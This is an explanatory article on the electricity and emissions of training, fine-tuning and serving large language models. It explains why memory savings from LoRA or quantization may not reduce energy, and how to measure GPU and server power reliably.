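# The energy and carbon cost of fine-tuning and serving large language models, and why saving memory does not always save energy

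## Where a language model uses electricity, and how memory enters the sum

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and arranged in large matrices. These models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of multiplications at once, and most of the work is multiplying the weight matrices by numbers that represent the text. Electricity goes into doing this arithmetic, moving numbers between the GPU and its attached memory, and keeping the chip powered throughout.

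Projects often run out of GPU memory before any other resource. Two popular remedies are low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits. Both let a model run on smaller hardware, but they can reduce electricity use, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the run changes when it needs less memory.

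### The four stages of a model's life

Pretraining builds the model from a very large body of text. The GPU takes a batch of text, predicts each token from the ones before it (the forward pass), works out how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the usual count of two arithmetic operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 48 billion operations for every token of training text. Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task by running the same loop on a much smaller, specialised set of text.

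Loading a model copies its finished weights from storage into GPU memory, with hardly any arithmetic. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) measured the power draw of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU with a 700 W limit, as it loaded a 7-billion-weight model. The GPU drew about 71 W for 22 of the 30 seconds, while the server's ordinary processor (CPU) unpacked the file. Its draw peaked at 124 W during three seconds of copying, then settled at about 121 W.

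Inference means running the model to answer requests. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per weight per token. It has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the weights. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text at every step, the GPU stores intermediate results for each earlier token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. NVIDIA notes that the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of sequences in progress. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a model with 64 layers and a context of about 8,000 tokens needs 8 GiB of cache for one sequence, at one byte per number.

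Prefill draws high power briefly, while decode draws less power over many steps, according to *The Cost of Context* (2026). Decode usually uses more energy in total. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) fitted a line to measurements on an A100, the H100's predecessor, and found that each additional output token used about 1.72 joules, with a negligible share for prefill. Prefill's share would presumably be larger for a long document with a one-line answer.

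### Power, energy and emissions

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in joules (one watt for one second) or watt-hours (3,600 joules each). *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports that a small Nvidia Jetson board used 943 J (943 ÷ 3,600 = 0.262 Wh) to generate a 256-token answer with Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-weight model. An H100 running at its 700 W limit would use that much energy in about 1.35 seconds.

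A change that shortens a run can also increase its power draw. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) switched the prefill of larger models on an H100 from 32-bit numbers to shorter formats. This cut running time by up to a factor of ten but GPU energy by at most a factor of four, because the faster arithmetic units draw more power.

Many published energy figures cover only the GPU. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) lists what its own GPU-level estimates leave out, namely the CPU, the server's main memory, networking, storage, power-supply losses and cooling. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that accelerators use 50–70% of a data centre's energy, leaving 30–50% for everything else. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing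 equipment uses. Carbon intensity is the emissions per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. For example, with a PUE of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh, each kilowatt-hour used for computing results in 480 g of emissions.

### Three things that "memory" can mean

Capacity occupied is how many gigabytes the weights and working data fill. Memory traffic is how many bytes move between GPU memory and the arithmetic units during a run; a GPU may read the same gigabyte thousands of times, or not at all. Device count is how many GPUs are needed to hold the weights and working data.

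The amount of memory a model needs and the amount of data moved to and from memory can change in opposite directions. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, takes about 1,120 GB to hold the weights and the values training stores for each weight. LoRA reduces this to 142 GB, so the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs falls from 14 to 2. Yet in the paper's profile of a single layer, adding the LoRA matrices raised memory traffic to about 2.64 times its level without them.

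The basic formula is

energy = average power × time

and there are no gigabytes in it. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, break the power down into its causes:

energy = sum of (activity × energy per unit of activity) + static power × time

Activity here means operations performed and bytes moved, and static power is what the chip draws regardless of what it is doing. The paper's figures for an A100 are 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in the matrix units and about 105 picojoules per byte from GPU memory, so fetching one byte takes as much energy as 150 operations. Work that runs at the same time as a slower step adds energy without adding time, so timing a run is a poor substitute for adding up its energy. Some of the paper's A100 runs took the same time to within 10% but differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per GPU.

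Memory chips of this type use energy to hold data because they lose their contents unless circuits refresh them constantly. But the refresh covers every row, whether or not it holds data. Vadari filled the memory of four GPU models in steps, up to 72 GB on one of them, and measured a change in power of less than 1 W on each. Occupying less memory therefore saves electricity only if it also changes the data traffic, the arithmetic, the running time or the number of GPUs.

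### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

A kernel is one program that runs on the GPU, such as a single matrix multiplication. It fetches data and does arithmetic on it. The GPU can largely overlap the two, so the slower one determines how long the kernel takes. A kernel is compute-bound if the arithmetic is slower and memory-bound if the fetching is slower.

A kernel's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. A GPU's machine balance is its peak rate of arithmetic divided by its memory bandwidth. A kernel is compute-bound if its intensity is above the GPU's machine balance, and memory-bound if it is below.

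NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The first figure applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros, and How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* halves it to about 989 trillion for ordinary ones. The H100 can therefore do about 295 operations for each byte it moves (989 ÷ 3.35). The H200 has the same arithmetic rate but moves 4.8 trillion bytes per second, according to the specifications in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), so its ratio is about 206.

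The intensity of a matrix multiplication follows from counting. Take B tokens, each represented by D numbers, and a weight matrix of D by F. The multiplication needs 2BDF operations. At two bytes per number, the GPU reads 2BD bytes of input and 2DF bytes of weights, and writes 2BF bytes of output. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives

intensity = BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

When B is much smaller than D and F, the weights account for most of the memory traffic, and arithmetic intensity is close to B, the number of tokens that share one reading of the weights.

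Suppose D and F are both 8,192. The weights occupy 134 MB, which an H100 can read in 40 microseconds at best. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.14 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time. For 1,024 tokens, the arithmetic takes 139 microseconds and the data transfer takes about 50, so the multiplication is compute-bound.

This explains most of the difference between prefill and decode. Prefill processes the prompt's tokens together, so a thousand-token prompt is well above the threshold. Decode for a single user processes one token per pass, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at one to two operations per byte. Increasing the batch size, the number of sequences the GPU processes together, moves decode closer to being compute-bound. Training processes whole sequences in large batches, so *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes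 pretraining as compute-bound, and Zhu and colleagues find that ordinary fine-tuning also performs enough operations per byte to be compute-bound.

Delavande and colleagues found, however, that prefill in their smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, stayed memory-bound at most of the prompt lengths they tried. Batching also does not help every part of decode. Sequences in a batch share the weights, but each has its own KV cache, so reading the caches stays memory-bound at any batch size.

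Moving data also takes far more energy than arithmetic when a model generates text for a single user. For an H100, Vartziotis and colleagues use 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit moved. At those rates, one decode step of an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits uses 0.008 J for its 16 billion operations and 1.5 J to read its weights, which total 128 billion bits. The step lasts at least 4.8 milliseconds, which adds 0.6 J at an idle draw of 120 W. This idealised estimate leaves out the KV cache and the arithmetic wasted on narrow batches. Even with these included, data movement would take far more energy than arithmetic. Karfakis and colleagues found that GPUs pad such batches to a fixed width, and that the padding took up to a fifth of the activity-related energy in small-batch decode on an A100.

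Memory-bound work does not always draw little power. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that although decode was memory-bound on both a laptop GPU and a Jetson board, average power stayed constant across inputs because the memory system itself stays busy. The gap between the phases that *The Cost of Context* describes may well depend on chip size.

### How a memory saving can lower energy

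**Moving fewer bytes uses less energy.** If the weights take 8 bits instead of 16 and the GPU reads them in that form, the 1.5 J in the example above falls to 0.75 J. The benefit is greatest in small-batch decode, where weight traffic dominates, and shrinks as batches grow. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that with 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, work becomes compute-bound at half the batch size it would with 16-bit weights. Beyond that point, reducing traffic no longer saves time.

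Freed memory can hold the KV caches of more sequences, which allows larger batches. In the same example, if 32 users share one reading of the weights, that reading uses about 0.05 J per user. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. The gains shrink as the GPU fills up. Qwen 3 32B, a 32-billion-weight model, used 0.209 J per token at a batch size of 128 on a B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, and 0.151 J at 512. To get these savings, the operator has to raise the batch size, and enough requests have to be waiting.

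Running a model on fewer GPUs can save energy, because each GPU adds its own static power and GPUs that share a model also spend time and energy exchanging results. At a fixed batch size, adding GPUs raised energy per token in every B200 comparison that Chung and colleagues made and in 93% of those on the H100. The saving can disappear if using fewer GPUs leaves too little memory for a large batch. One H100 running GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had room for a batch of only 64. Two H100s had room for a batch of 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68% below that of the single GPU.

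### How a memory saving can raise energy

GPUs often cannot calculate directly with numbers in the compressed format, so they first have to convert them back to a wider one (dequantization). This conversion adds kernels and memory traffic. Delavande and colleagues found that during decode, one common 8-bit method often used two to three times as much energy as uncompressed 32-bit weights, even though its weights took up a quarter of the space.

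Slower kernels use more static energy, because the GPU draws static power for as long as the job runs. The LoRA matrices need very little arithmetic but can still take a long time to multiply. One side of each matrix, its rank, is typically 16 or so, which limits the multiplication to about 16 operations per byte moved to or from memory. An H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Zhu and colleagues found that attaching LoRA to a frozen layer slowed the layer's forward pass by roughly 40%, even though the LoRA matrices hold under 1% of the weights. This result does not show whether LoRA is slower than full fine-tuning, which has more gradients to compute.

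The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all can be impractical. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that they would take up 84 TB for a 64-layer model with 4 million tokens per batch. The usual solution is to discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. Redoing the entire forward pass saves memory but increases the arithmetic by a third, from six operations per weight per token to eight.

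Karfakis and colleagues simulated training a 70-billion-weight model on 64 A100s. Doubling each GPU's memory saved at most 6% of the energy when the training set-up stayed the same, because the added memory went unused. When they let the set-up change, so that the GPUs could keep their intermediate results and split the model less finely, the saving was 28%.

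## Measuring the energy of a run

Whether a memory saving lowers the energy of a particular run depends on the hardware, the software and the workload, so the energy usually has to be measured. The steps, in order, are to set the measurement boundary, choose an instrument, warm up the hardware, repeat the run, record idle power, and divide the energy by a functional unit such as a token or a request.

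### The boundary

An energy figure can cover the GPU alone, the whole server or the facility. Facility figures are usually the server's energy multiplied by the facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE).

The rest of the server can draw more power than the GPU. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s, two CPUs and 2,000 GB of main memory. With the server idle, the meter read 783 W more than the GPU, CPU and memory sensors combined. When they trained image-recognition models on one of the GPUs, that GPU drew 146 to 305 W.

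Adding a constant to the GPU's power reading accounts for the rest of the server if the CPU's load is steady. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, compared the GPU's own readings with external server-level readings on two Nvidia cards. The relationship was almost exactly linear, with a fixed offset for the rest of the machine. On the four-GPU server, however, the power missing from the GPU readings rose from 783 W to 811 W when the CPUs calculated prime numbers, and to 941 W in a stress test of the CPUs and memory. Some methods save GPU memory by moving data into the server's main memory, and a GPU-only figure leaves out the extra energy used there.

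### The GPU's built-in sensor

Most Nvidia GPUs measure their own power draw. The supply current passes through a resistor with a very small, known resistance. A chip on the card calculates the current from the voltage across the resistor, then multiplies it by the supply voltage to get the power. Programs read the result through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), and the command-line tool nvidia-smi displays it.

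In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested this sensor on more than 70 GPUs and checked about 20 of them against an external meter. Under a steady load, most readings were within 5% of the meter's. Nvidia's documentation gives a margin of error of 5 W, but a 5% error on an H100 drawing 700 W is 35 W. The error on any one card is almost exactly proportional to the power, so the sensor can reliably rank two methods on the same card. It is less reliable for comparing two cards, because their errors can be in opposite directions.

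Timing causes larger errors. The A100's sensor produces a new value every 100 milliseconds, but that value is an average over only the last 25. The other 75% of the run goes unmeasured. Newer drivers offer two readings, "average" and "instant", which cover different stretches of time:

| GPU and reading | New value every | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
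| H100, default ("average") | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
| H100, "instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| RTX 3090, default ("average") | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
| RTX 3090, "instant" | 100 ms | 100 ms |

The GH200 combines a Hopper GPU with an Nvidia CPU. Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" power reading includes the CPU's power and covers only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity.

Gaps in the sensor's coverage matter when the load rises and falls in step with the sensor. If power is constant, any 25-millisecond sample is representative. On an A100, the same short program gave readings from 80 W to 200 W. With loads that repeated every 100 or 800 milliseconds, the measured energy scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding a few 25-millisecond pauses, so that the sensor caught different parts of the cycle, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

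A one-second average has the opposite problem, because the first readings of a run still include the time before it started. When the team ran nine ordinary programs once each and accepted the readings as they came, the energy was wrong by 39% on average. Their recommended procedure reduced the error to about 5%:

1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds, with eight short pauses if the sensor has gaps.
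2. Do this four times, with a random delay before each trial.
3. Discard the readings from the period when power is still rising, and shift the rest back in time to line up with the work.

The program that collects the readings can introduce errors. Kocher and colleagues asked nvidia-smi for ten readings a second during training, but in 39% of the epochs (passes through the training data) they got no more than ten readings in about 12 seconds. Energy per epoch measured with nvidia-smi had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter, compared with 0.99 when they called NVML directly. Over complete training runs, the correlation for nvidia-smi was also 0.99.

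Polling faster than the sensor updates does not help. In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026) polled a GH200's sensor every 10 milliseconds, so about nine in ten readings would have repeated the one before. If the GPU keeps a running total of the energy it has used, a simpler method is to read the total before and after the run and subtract. This removes errors from slow polling, but presumably not errors in the sensor itself.

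An external meter can record changes in power that occur between a built-in sensor's readings. In *PowerSensor3*, van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) describe a meter they built that sits between the power supply and the card and takes 20,000 samples a second. On an Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada, it recorded short dips in power that were missing from NVML's readings, taken about ten times a second. It also showed that the card took more than a second to return to idle after the work ended. On an AMD W7700, the built-in sensor's readings closely matched the meter's.

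These tests did not cover Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the RTX 5090. In slides from July 2026, the Polytechnique Montréal research group DORSAL (2026) described the RTX 5090's energy reporting as "not particularly well studied".

### Counters in the processor

Intel processors count the energy they use through a feature called RAPL (running average power limit), and AMD processors have a similar one. The processor adds to a counter as it runs, and a program reads the counter before and after the job. *HPC HW Power Monitoring*, a guide to power-measurement systems, explains that software converts the counts from hardware units to joules and that reading them requires privileged access. Users of a shared machine may therefore need an administrator's help.

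RAPL divides the processor into domains. The "package" domain covers the whole chip and already contains the "core" domain, so adding the two would count the cores' energy twice. Neither includes disks or a separate graphics card.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites evidence of a 99% correlation between RAPL readings and electricity measured at the wall on Intel processors, but found no equivalent evidence for AMD. According to CodeCarbon's documentation, AMD's core counter gives very low values. Even when two readings are highly correlated, one can be far too low throughout, because correlation measures only how closely they rise and fall together.

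### CodeCarbon and its rule for memory

CodeCarbon is a widely used Python library that combines these sources and converts the total to emissions. It takes GPU power from NVML and CPU power from RAPL. According to its documentation, it estimates CPU power from the chip's rated power and load, or uses a constant, if RAPL is unavailable. It leaves out the GPU if there is no supported GPU library. By default it samples power every 15 seconds, which is too infrequent to measure a short run well unless the hardware keeps a running energy total. It does not list disks, networking or cooling separately.

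CodeCarbon normally estimates main memory's power with a rule of thumb. Older versions assumed 3 W for every 8 GB, or 750 W on the server with 2,000 GB. Kocher and colleagues put the real figure at 12 W. By luck, the 738 W excess offset most of the 783 W that no sensor measured, so CodeCarbon's total was within 10.3% of the meter's. The team then replaced the rule with measurements of the server's unaccounted power. This cut the largest error to 8.9%, or to 6.6% when they calibrated with a CPU load similar to the real run's.

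Version 3 of CodeCarbon estimates memory power at 5 W per slot and calculates the number of slots from the amount of memory, assuming up to 128 GB in each. For 2,000 GB, it gives 16 slots and about 80 W. This is closer to the memory's actual power, but the total for the same server would be much further from the meter reading, because the two errors would no longer cancel.

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested CodeCarbon 3.0.1 on a workstation with an RTX 4090. He plugged the machine into a basic energy meter, filmed the display and extracted the readings with image-recognition software. Across 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, CodeCarbon's estimates followed the pattern of the meter's readings but were consistently 20–30% too low. The absolute errors were far larger when the image classifiers ran on the CPU alone.

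Leaving out a constant amount of power can bias comparisons towards slower methods. Suppose a tool omits 100 W of the server's power. It then misses 1,000 J for a method that takes 10 seconds and 2,000 J for one that takes 20. A method that saves memory but runs longer would therefore look better than it is.

### Meters at the socket

A socket meter measures all the energy the machine draws, including the power supply's losses. It cannot show how much each component used, or how much each program used when several run at once. Jay, Ostapenco and colleagues (2023) add that physical meters are expensive and hard to deploy on a large scale. The cost is small for a single workstation, since a basic meter like Fischer's sells for under €10.

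Data-centre servers often have a management controller that reports the power of the whole machine. Kocher and colleagues note that it typically gives a reading only once every five minutes, which is enough for a long run with a constant load. For most purposes, it works well to use the GPU's sensor to compare methods and a socket meter or management controller to measure the total.

### Why rated power is not a measurement

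When no readings are available, people often estimate energy by multiplying running time by a rated power, such as the GPU's power limit. Fischer also tested this approach, using a fixed 300 W for the GPU. The estimates were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones. The workstation's highest measured draw was 534 W.

GPU power also changes with the settings of a run. Enskat and Wiesner measured average training power at different batch sizes. An RTX 4070 Ti drew 97 W at a batch size of 1 and 169 W at 128, while an A100's power rose from 189 W to 307 W. Assuming a fixed wattage would have been nearly right only for the L4, a small card whose power rose from 63 W to 70 W.

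A study of fine-tuning on a consumer card shows what can go wrong. Avinash (2025), in *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on an RTX 4060 with 8 GB of memory. The card's driver reported no power values, so Avinash assumed 95 W as a central estimate, with a range from 80 W to the card's limit of 115 W. Dividing watts by tokens per second gives joules per token:

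| Run | Tokens per second | J per token at 95 W | J per token at 80–115 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.190 | 0.160–0.230 |
| 2 | 628 | 0.151 | 0.127–0.183 |
| 3 | 360 | 0.264 | 0.222–0.319 |

Because the calculation uses the same wattage for every run, energy per token is inversely proportional to speed. The article's observation that faster runs generally used less energy per token therefore follows from the formula, whatever power the card actually drew. If run 1 drew 80 W and run 2 drew 115 W, run 1 would have used less energy per token despite being slower. This is plausible because run 2 had the larger batch, which can increase power draw. Only run 2's advantage over run 3 holds for every wattage in the range.

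The speed comparison is also flawed because no two runs differ in only one setting. Run 1 used a batch size of 1, a length limit of 512 tokens and a standard optimizer (the part of the software that updates the weights). Run 2 used a batch size of 2, a limit of 2,048 tokens and an optimizer that needs less memory. Run 3 kept the second optimizer but changed the length limit and the number format. The results therefore cannot show that the optimizer caused the 25% gain in speed or that the number format caused the loss. The study included no full fine-tuning run, so it cannot show whether LoRA saves energy.

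Two versions of the same model can draw very different amounts of power. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, repair faulty programs on a GH200. One 8-bit version took 187% longer than the original but used 542% more energy, so its average power more than doubled. Multiplying the run time by a fixed wattage would have put the increase in energy at only 187%.

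A few metered runs are often enough to estimate the energy of the rest. Enskat and Wiesner did this for training, using the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic rate that a run achieves (model FLOPs utilization, or MFU). They fitted a straight line between MFU and power for each of six GPUs, with average errors of 3.5% to 13.7%. Fitting a separate line for each batch size and number format reduced the error to about 1%, though they tested these lines on the same data they had fitted. The method fails for memory-bound work. At a batch size of 1, MFU was close to zero while most of the GPUs still drew about half to two-thirds of their full-batch power, so the method would not suit decode for a single user.

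### Warming up, repeating and recording idle power

The first run on a GPU is not typical because the software is still reserving memory and preparing kernels, and the chip has not reached its normal speed. In van der Vlugt and colleagues' test, the RTX 4000 Ada jumped to about 95 W at the start of a job and climbed to 120 W as its clock sped up. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Engineering* (2026) reports that a hotter GPU uses more energy for the same computation, so the second of two methods tested back to back may look less efficient than it is. Alternating the order of the methods, with the same pause between runs, avoids this.

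Delavande and colleagues ran each request five times as a warm-up and then averaged ten repeats. Enskat and Wiesner repeated each set-up four times, with long gaps between repeats, and found that average power varied by 0.2% to 1.7% from repeat to repeat, depending on the GPU. A difference of 1% between two methods could therefore be due to chance. Repeating a run does not correct the error from a sensor that always reads 5% too low.

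Idle power should be measured with the model loaded and no request running, since an empty GPU can draw less. Subtracting it from the measured power gives the extra energy the work caused, which is the relevant figure if the GPU would have been on anyway. Including it gives all the energy used during the run. The choice can affect the result when methods take different times. For example, suppose an H100 idles at 120 W, and one method draws 420 W for 10 seconds while another draws 335 W for 14 seconds. Above idle, they use 3,000 J and 3,010 J. In total, they use 4,200 J and 4,690 J, so the slower method uses 12% more.

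Idle power is also useful for checking published figures. Delavande and colleagues sent requests to a Llama 3.1 8B server every 500 milliseconds and reported energy use as low as 0.0011 Wh, or about 4 J, per request. An H100 idling at 120 W uses 60 J in half a second, fifteen times as much. The reported value must exclude most of the time between requests or contain an error, so it is not a reliable measure of a request's full energy use.

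### Dividing by a functional unit

Inference energy can be reported per output token, input token, request or correctly solved task. Requests are a natural unit for users, but a long answer can take many times the energy of a short one, so a per-request figure should include the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

Energy per token can depend on whether padding is counted. When software processes prompts of different lengths together, it may fill out the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. From the same measurements, Delavande and colleagues found that prefill energy per real input token rose with batch size, while energy per processed token, padding included, stayed the same.

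A report could give the energy of fine-tuning per training token or per complete run that reaches a given level of quality. The per-token figure does not account for one method needing more training steps than another to reach that level.

### Separating prefill from decode

A sensor that updates every 100 milliseconds cannot easily mark the moment when prefill ends and decode begins. Delavande and colleagues got round this by measuring two runs with the same prompt. In the first, the model stops after one token, so nearly all the energy goes into prefill. In the second, the model writes the full answer. The difference is the energy of decode:

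decode energy = energy of the full run − energy of the one-token run

Prefill already produces the first token, so for an answer of N tokens the difference covers N − 1.

The one-token run can be very short. An 8-billion-weight model needs about 19 trillion operations to read a 1,200-token prompt, which an H100 could do in roughly 20 milliseconds at its peak 16-bit rate. The tester therefore has to repeat the run in a loop for several seconds to give the sensor enough to measure. Some servers reuse the KV cache of a recent prompt, so the tester also has to turn this feature off. Otherwise, the server skips most of the prefill after the first pass.

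Subtracting the one-token run from the full run to estimate decode energy also magnifies random errors when the answer is short. Suppose the full run uses 300 J and the one-token run 250 J, each with a random error of 3%. The decode estimate is then 50 J, with an error of about 12 J, or 23% of the estimate. For a long answer that takes 2,000 J to decode, the error is only about 3%. A constant error behaves differently. If the sensor always reads 5% too low, the prefill and decode estimates are both 5% too low and their ratio is unchanged.

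### From power samples to watt-hours per request

The following example uses invented but realistic numbers. A server with one H100 answers a batch of 20 requests in 10 seconds. The GPU's default reading is an average over the previous second, so ten readings, one at the end of each second, cover the run:

380, 420, 430, 425, 430, 415, 420, 430, 425 and 425 W

Each reading applies to one second, so the energy in joules is the sum of the readings, 4,200 J. The average over 20 requests is 210 J per request, or 0.058 Wh (1 Wh is 3,600 J). A 5% sensor error would change this by about 0.003 Wh.

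During the 10-second run, the GPU's idle draw of 120 W accounts for 1,200 J of the total. A socket meter shows that the whole server draws 800 W on average, or 8,000 J over the run. The server then waits 10 seconds for the next batch at 450 W, which adds 4,500 J. The data centre has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2.

| What the figure includes | Energy for the batch | Energy per request |
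|---|---|---|
| GPU, above idle | 3,000 J | 0.042 Wh |
| GPU, total | 4,200 J | 0.058 Wh |
| Whole server while working | 8,000 J | 0.111 Wh |
| Whole server, with the wait | 12,500 J | 0.174 Wh |
| Facility, with the wait | 15,000 J | 0.208 Wh |

The largest figure is five times the smallest, although every row describes the same 20 answers. Two published figures may differ by this much only because their measurement boundaries differ.

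### What to look for beside a published figure

- The boundary, and the PUE if the figure covers a facility.
- The GPU model, the number of GPUs and any power limit in force.
- The instrument, the sampling interval and, for Nvidia's sensor, the choice of "average" or "instant" reading. If the power is an assumption, the wattage and its source.
- The number of warm-up runs and repeats, with the spread of the results.
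- Idle power, and whether the total includes it and the time spent waiting for requests.
- The functional unit, with the batch size, number format, and prompt and answer lengths.

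## Choosing between full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only small matrices added to them. LoRA reduces the memory for weights and training state about sevenfold, but it removes only about a third of the arithmetic, and computing with the added matrices takes extra time. In comparisons on small models, LoRA's energy use has ranged from less than half that of full fine-tuning to about the same.

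### What LoRA adds to a layer

Suppose a layer has a weight matrix W with k rows and n columns. It receives a batch X of m tokens, each a list of k numbers, and multiplies X by W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds a second path through two narrow matrices, A (k by r) and B (r by n). The output becomes

Y = XW + α(XA)B

The rank r is small, often 16, and α is a constant that scales the add-on, or adapter. Many set-ups also apply dropout to A's input, X, setting random entries to zero to discourage memorisation. Training changes only A and B. Afterwards the user can add αAB to W, so the tuned model takes no longer to run than the original.

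*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, compared it with full fine-tuning of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. LoRA trained 10,000 times fewer weights and needed a third of the GPU memory. The paper also reports higher training throughput. Faster training at similar power would use less energy, so the energy saving depends largely on whether the speed-up holds in other settings.

### The memory saving

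Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps several numbers for every weight it updates. In a typical set-up these are the weight itself (2 bytes), its gradient (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages of past gradients (4 bytes each). That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 16nk bytes for the layer. A frozen weight needs only its own 2 bytes. With LoRA the layer therefore needs 2nk bytes for W, plus 16 bytes for each of the r(n + k) weights in the adapter:

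2nk + 16r(n + k)

Zhu and colleagues give the second term as 32r(n + k), twice what this count yields. The difference hardly matters in practice. With n = k = 4,096 and r = 16, full fine-tuning needs 268 MB for the layer, while LoRA needs 36 MB by this count and 38 MB by theirs. The adapter has 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of W's 16.8 million. Zhu and colleagues report 0.39%, which is the share for only one of the adapter's two matrices.

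Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights takes 128 GB of memory at 16 bytes per weight, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). LoRA freezes the weights, which reduces this to 16 GB plus the memory for the adapters. Neither figure includes the intermediate results of the forward pass, most of which LoRA still has to keep, so total memory falls by a smaller percentage than these figures suggest.

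### The arithmetic saving

Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, counts the large matrix multiplications in each layer. Full fine-tuning has three:

1. In the forward pass, the GPU multiplies the input by W.
2. In the backward pass, it multiplies the error signal by W to pass it back to the previous layer.
3. Also in the backward pass, it multiplies the error signal by the layer's input to get the gradient of W.

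Each multiplication takes two operations per weight per token, so full fine-tuning takes six. LoRA skips the third multiplication because W does not change, but it still needs the second because the adapters in earlier layers learn from the same error signal. That leaves four operations per weight, plus about 0.05 for an adapter of the size above, so LoRA uses just under a third fewer operations than full fine-tuning.

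LoRA saves proportionally less computation on long texts. The step in which a language model compares tokens with one another has no weights for LoRA to freeze, so its backward pass takes the same amount of computation as in full fine-tuning. This step makes up a larger share of the work as the text gets longer.

Full fine-tuning also moves a lot of data during the optimizer step, which updates the weights after each batch. With the storage described above, Adam reads 14 bytes and writes 14 bytes per weight. For a model with 1 billion weights, that is 28 GB of memory traffic, which takes an H100 at least 8.4 milliseconds. LoRA avoids nearly all of this traffic. The saving matters less for larger batches, because the arithmetic takes longer while the optimizer step takes the same time. At the H100's peak rate, the arithmetic of full fine-tuning takes 25 milliseconds for a batch of 4,096 tokens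 and over six seconds for a batch of a million.

### What the adapters cost

Zhu and colleagues profiled a LoRA layer of the size above on 8,192 tokens. Multiplying by the frozen matrix took only 59% of the forward time and 60% of the backward time. The adapter's multiplications took 11% and 20%. The rest went to dropout, scaling and adding the two paths, steps that read and write full-sized arrays but do almost no arithmetic. Doubling the rank to 32 made little difference, because most of the memory traffic comes from those arrays and not from A and B.

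These shares allow a rough comparison with full fine-tuning, which needs three units of time if each large multiplication takes one. LoRA needs 1 ÷ 0.59 units for the forward pass and 1 ÷ 0.60 for the backward pass, about 3.4 in total, so a layer with an adapter would take about 12% longer, not counting the optimizer step. The overhead should matter less in wider layers, because doubling both n and k quadruples the work in the large multiplications but only doubles the size of the arrays. If one unit is now the time for one of these larger multiplications, LoRA's total would fall to about 2.7 units.

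Ko timed both methods on an A100 with a batch size of 4. Adding the forward and backward times gives:

| Model | Tokens per sequence | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium (345 million weights) | 512 | 93 ms | 64 ms |
| GPT2-medium | 1,024 | 139 ms | 107 ms |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 512 | 142 ms | 104 ms |
| TinyLlama | 1,024 | 229 ms | 205 ms |
| GPT2-xl (1.5 billion) | 512 | 222 ms | 177 ms |
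| GPT2-xl | 1,024 | 437 ms | 343 ms |

LoRA took 11–47% longer than full fine-tuning. Ko attributes this to the GPU running the adapter's small kernels in sequence with the large ones, which adds more time than their share of the arithmetic would suggest.

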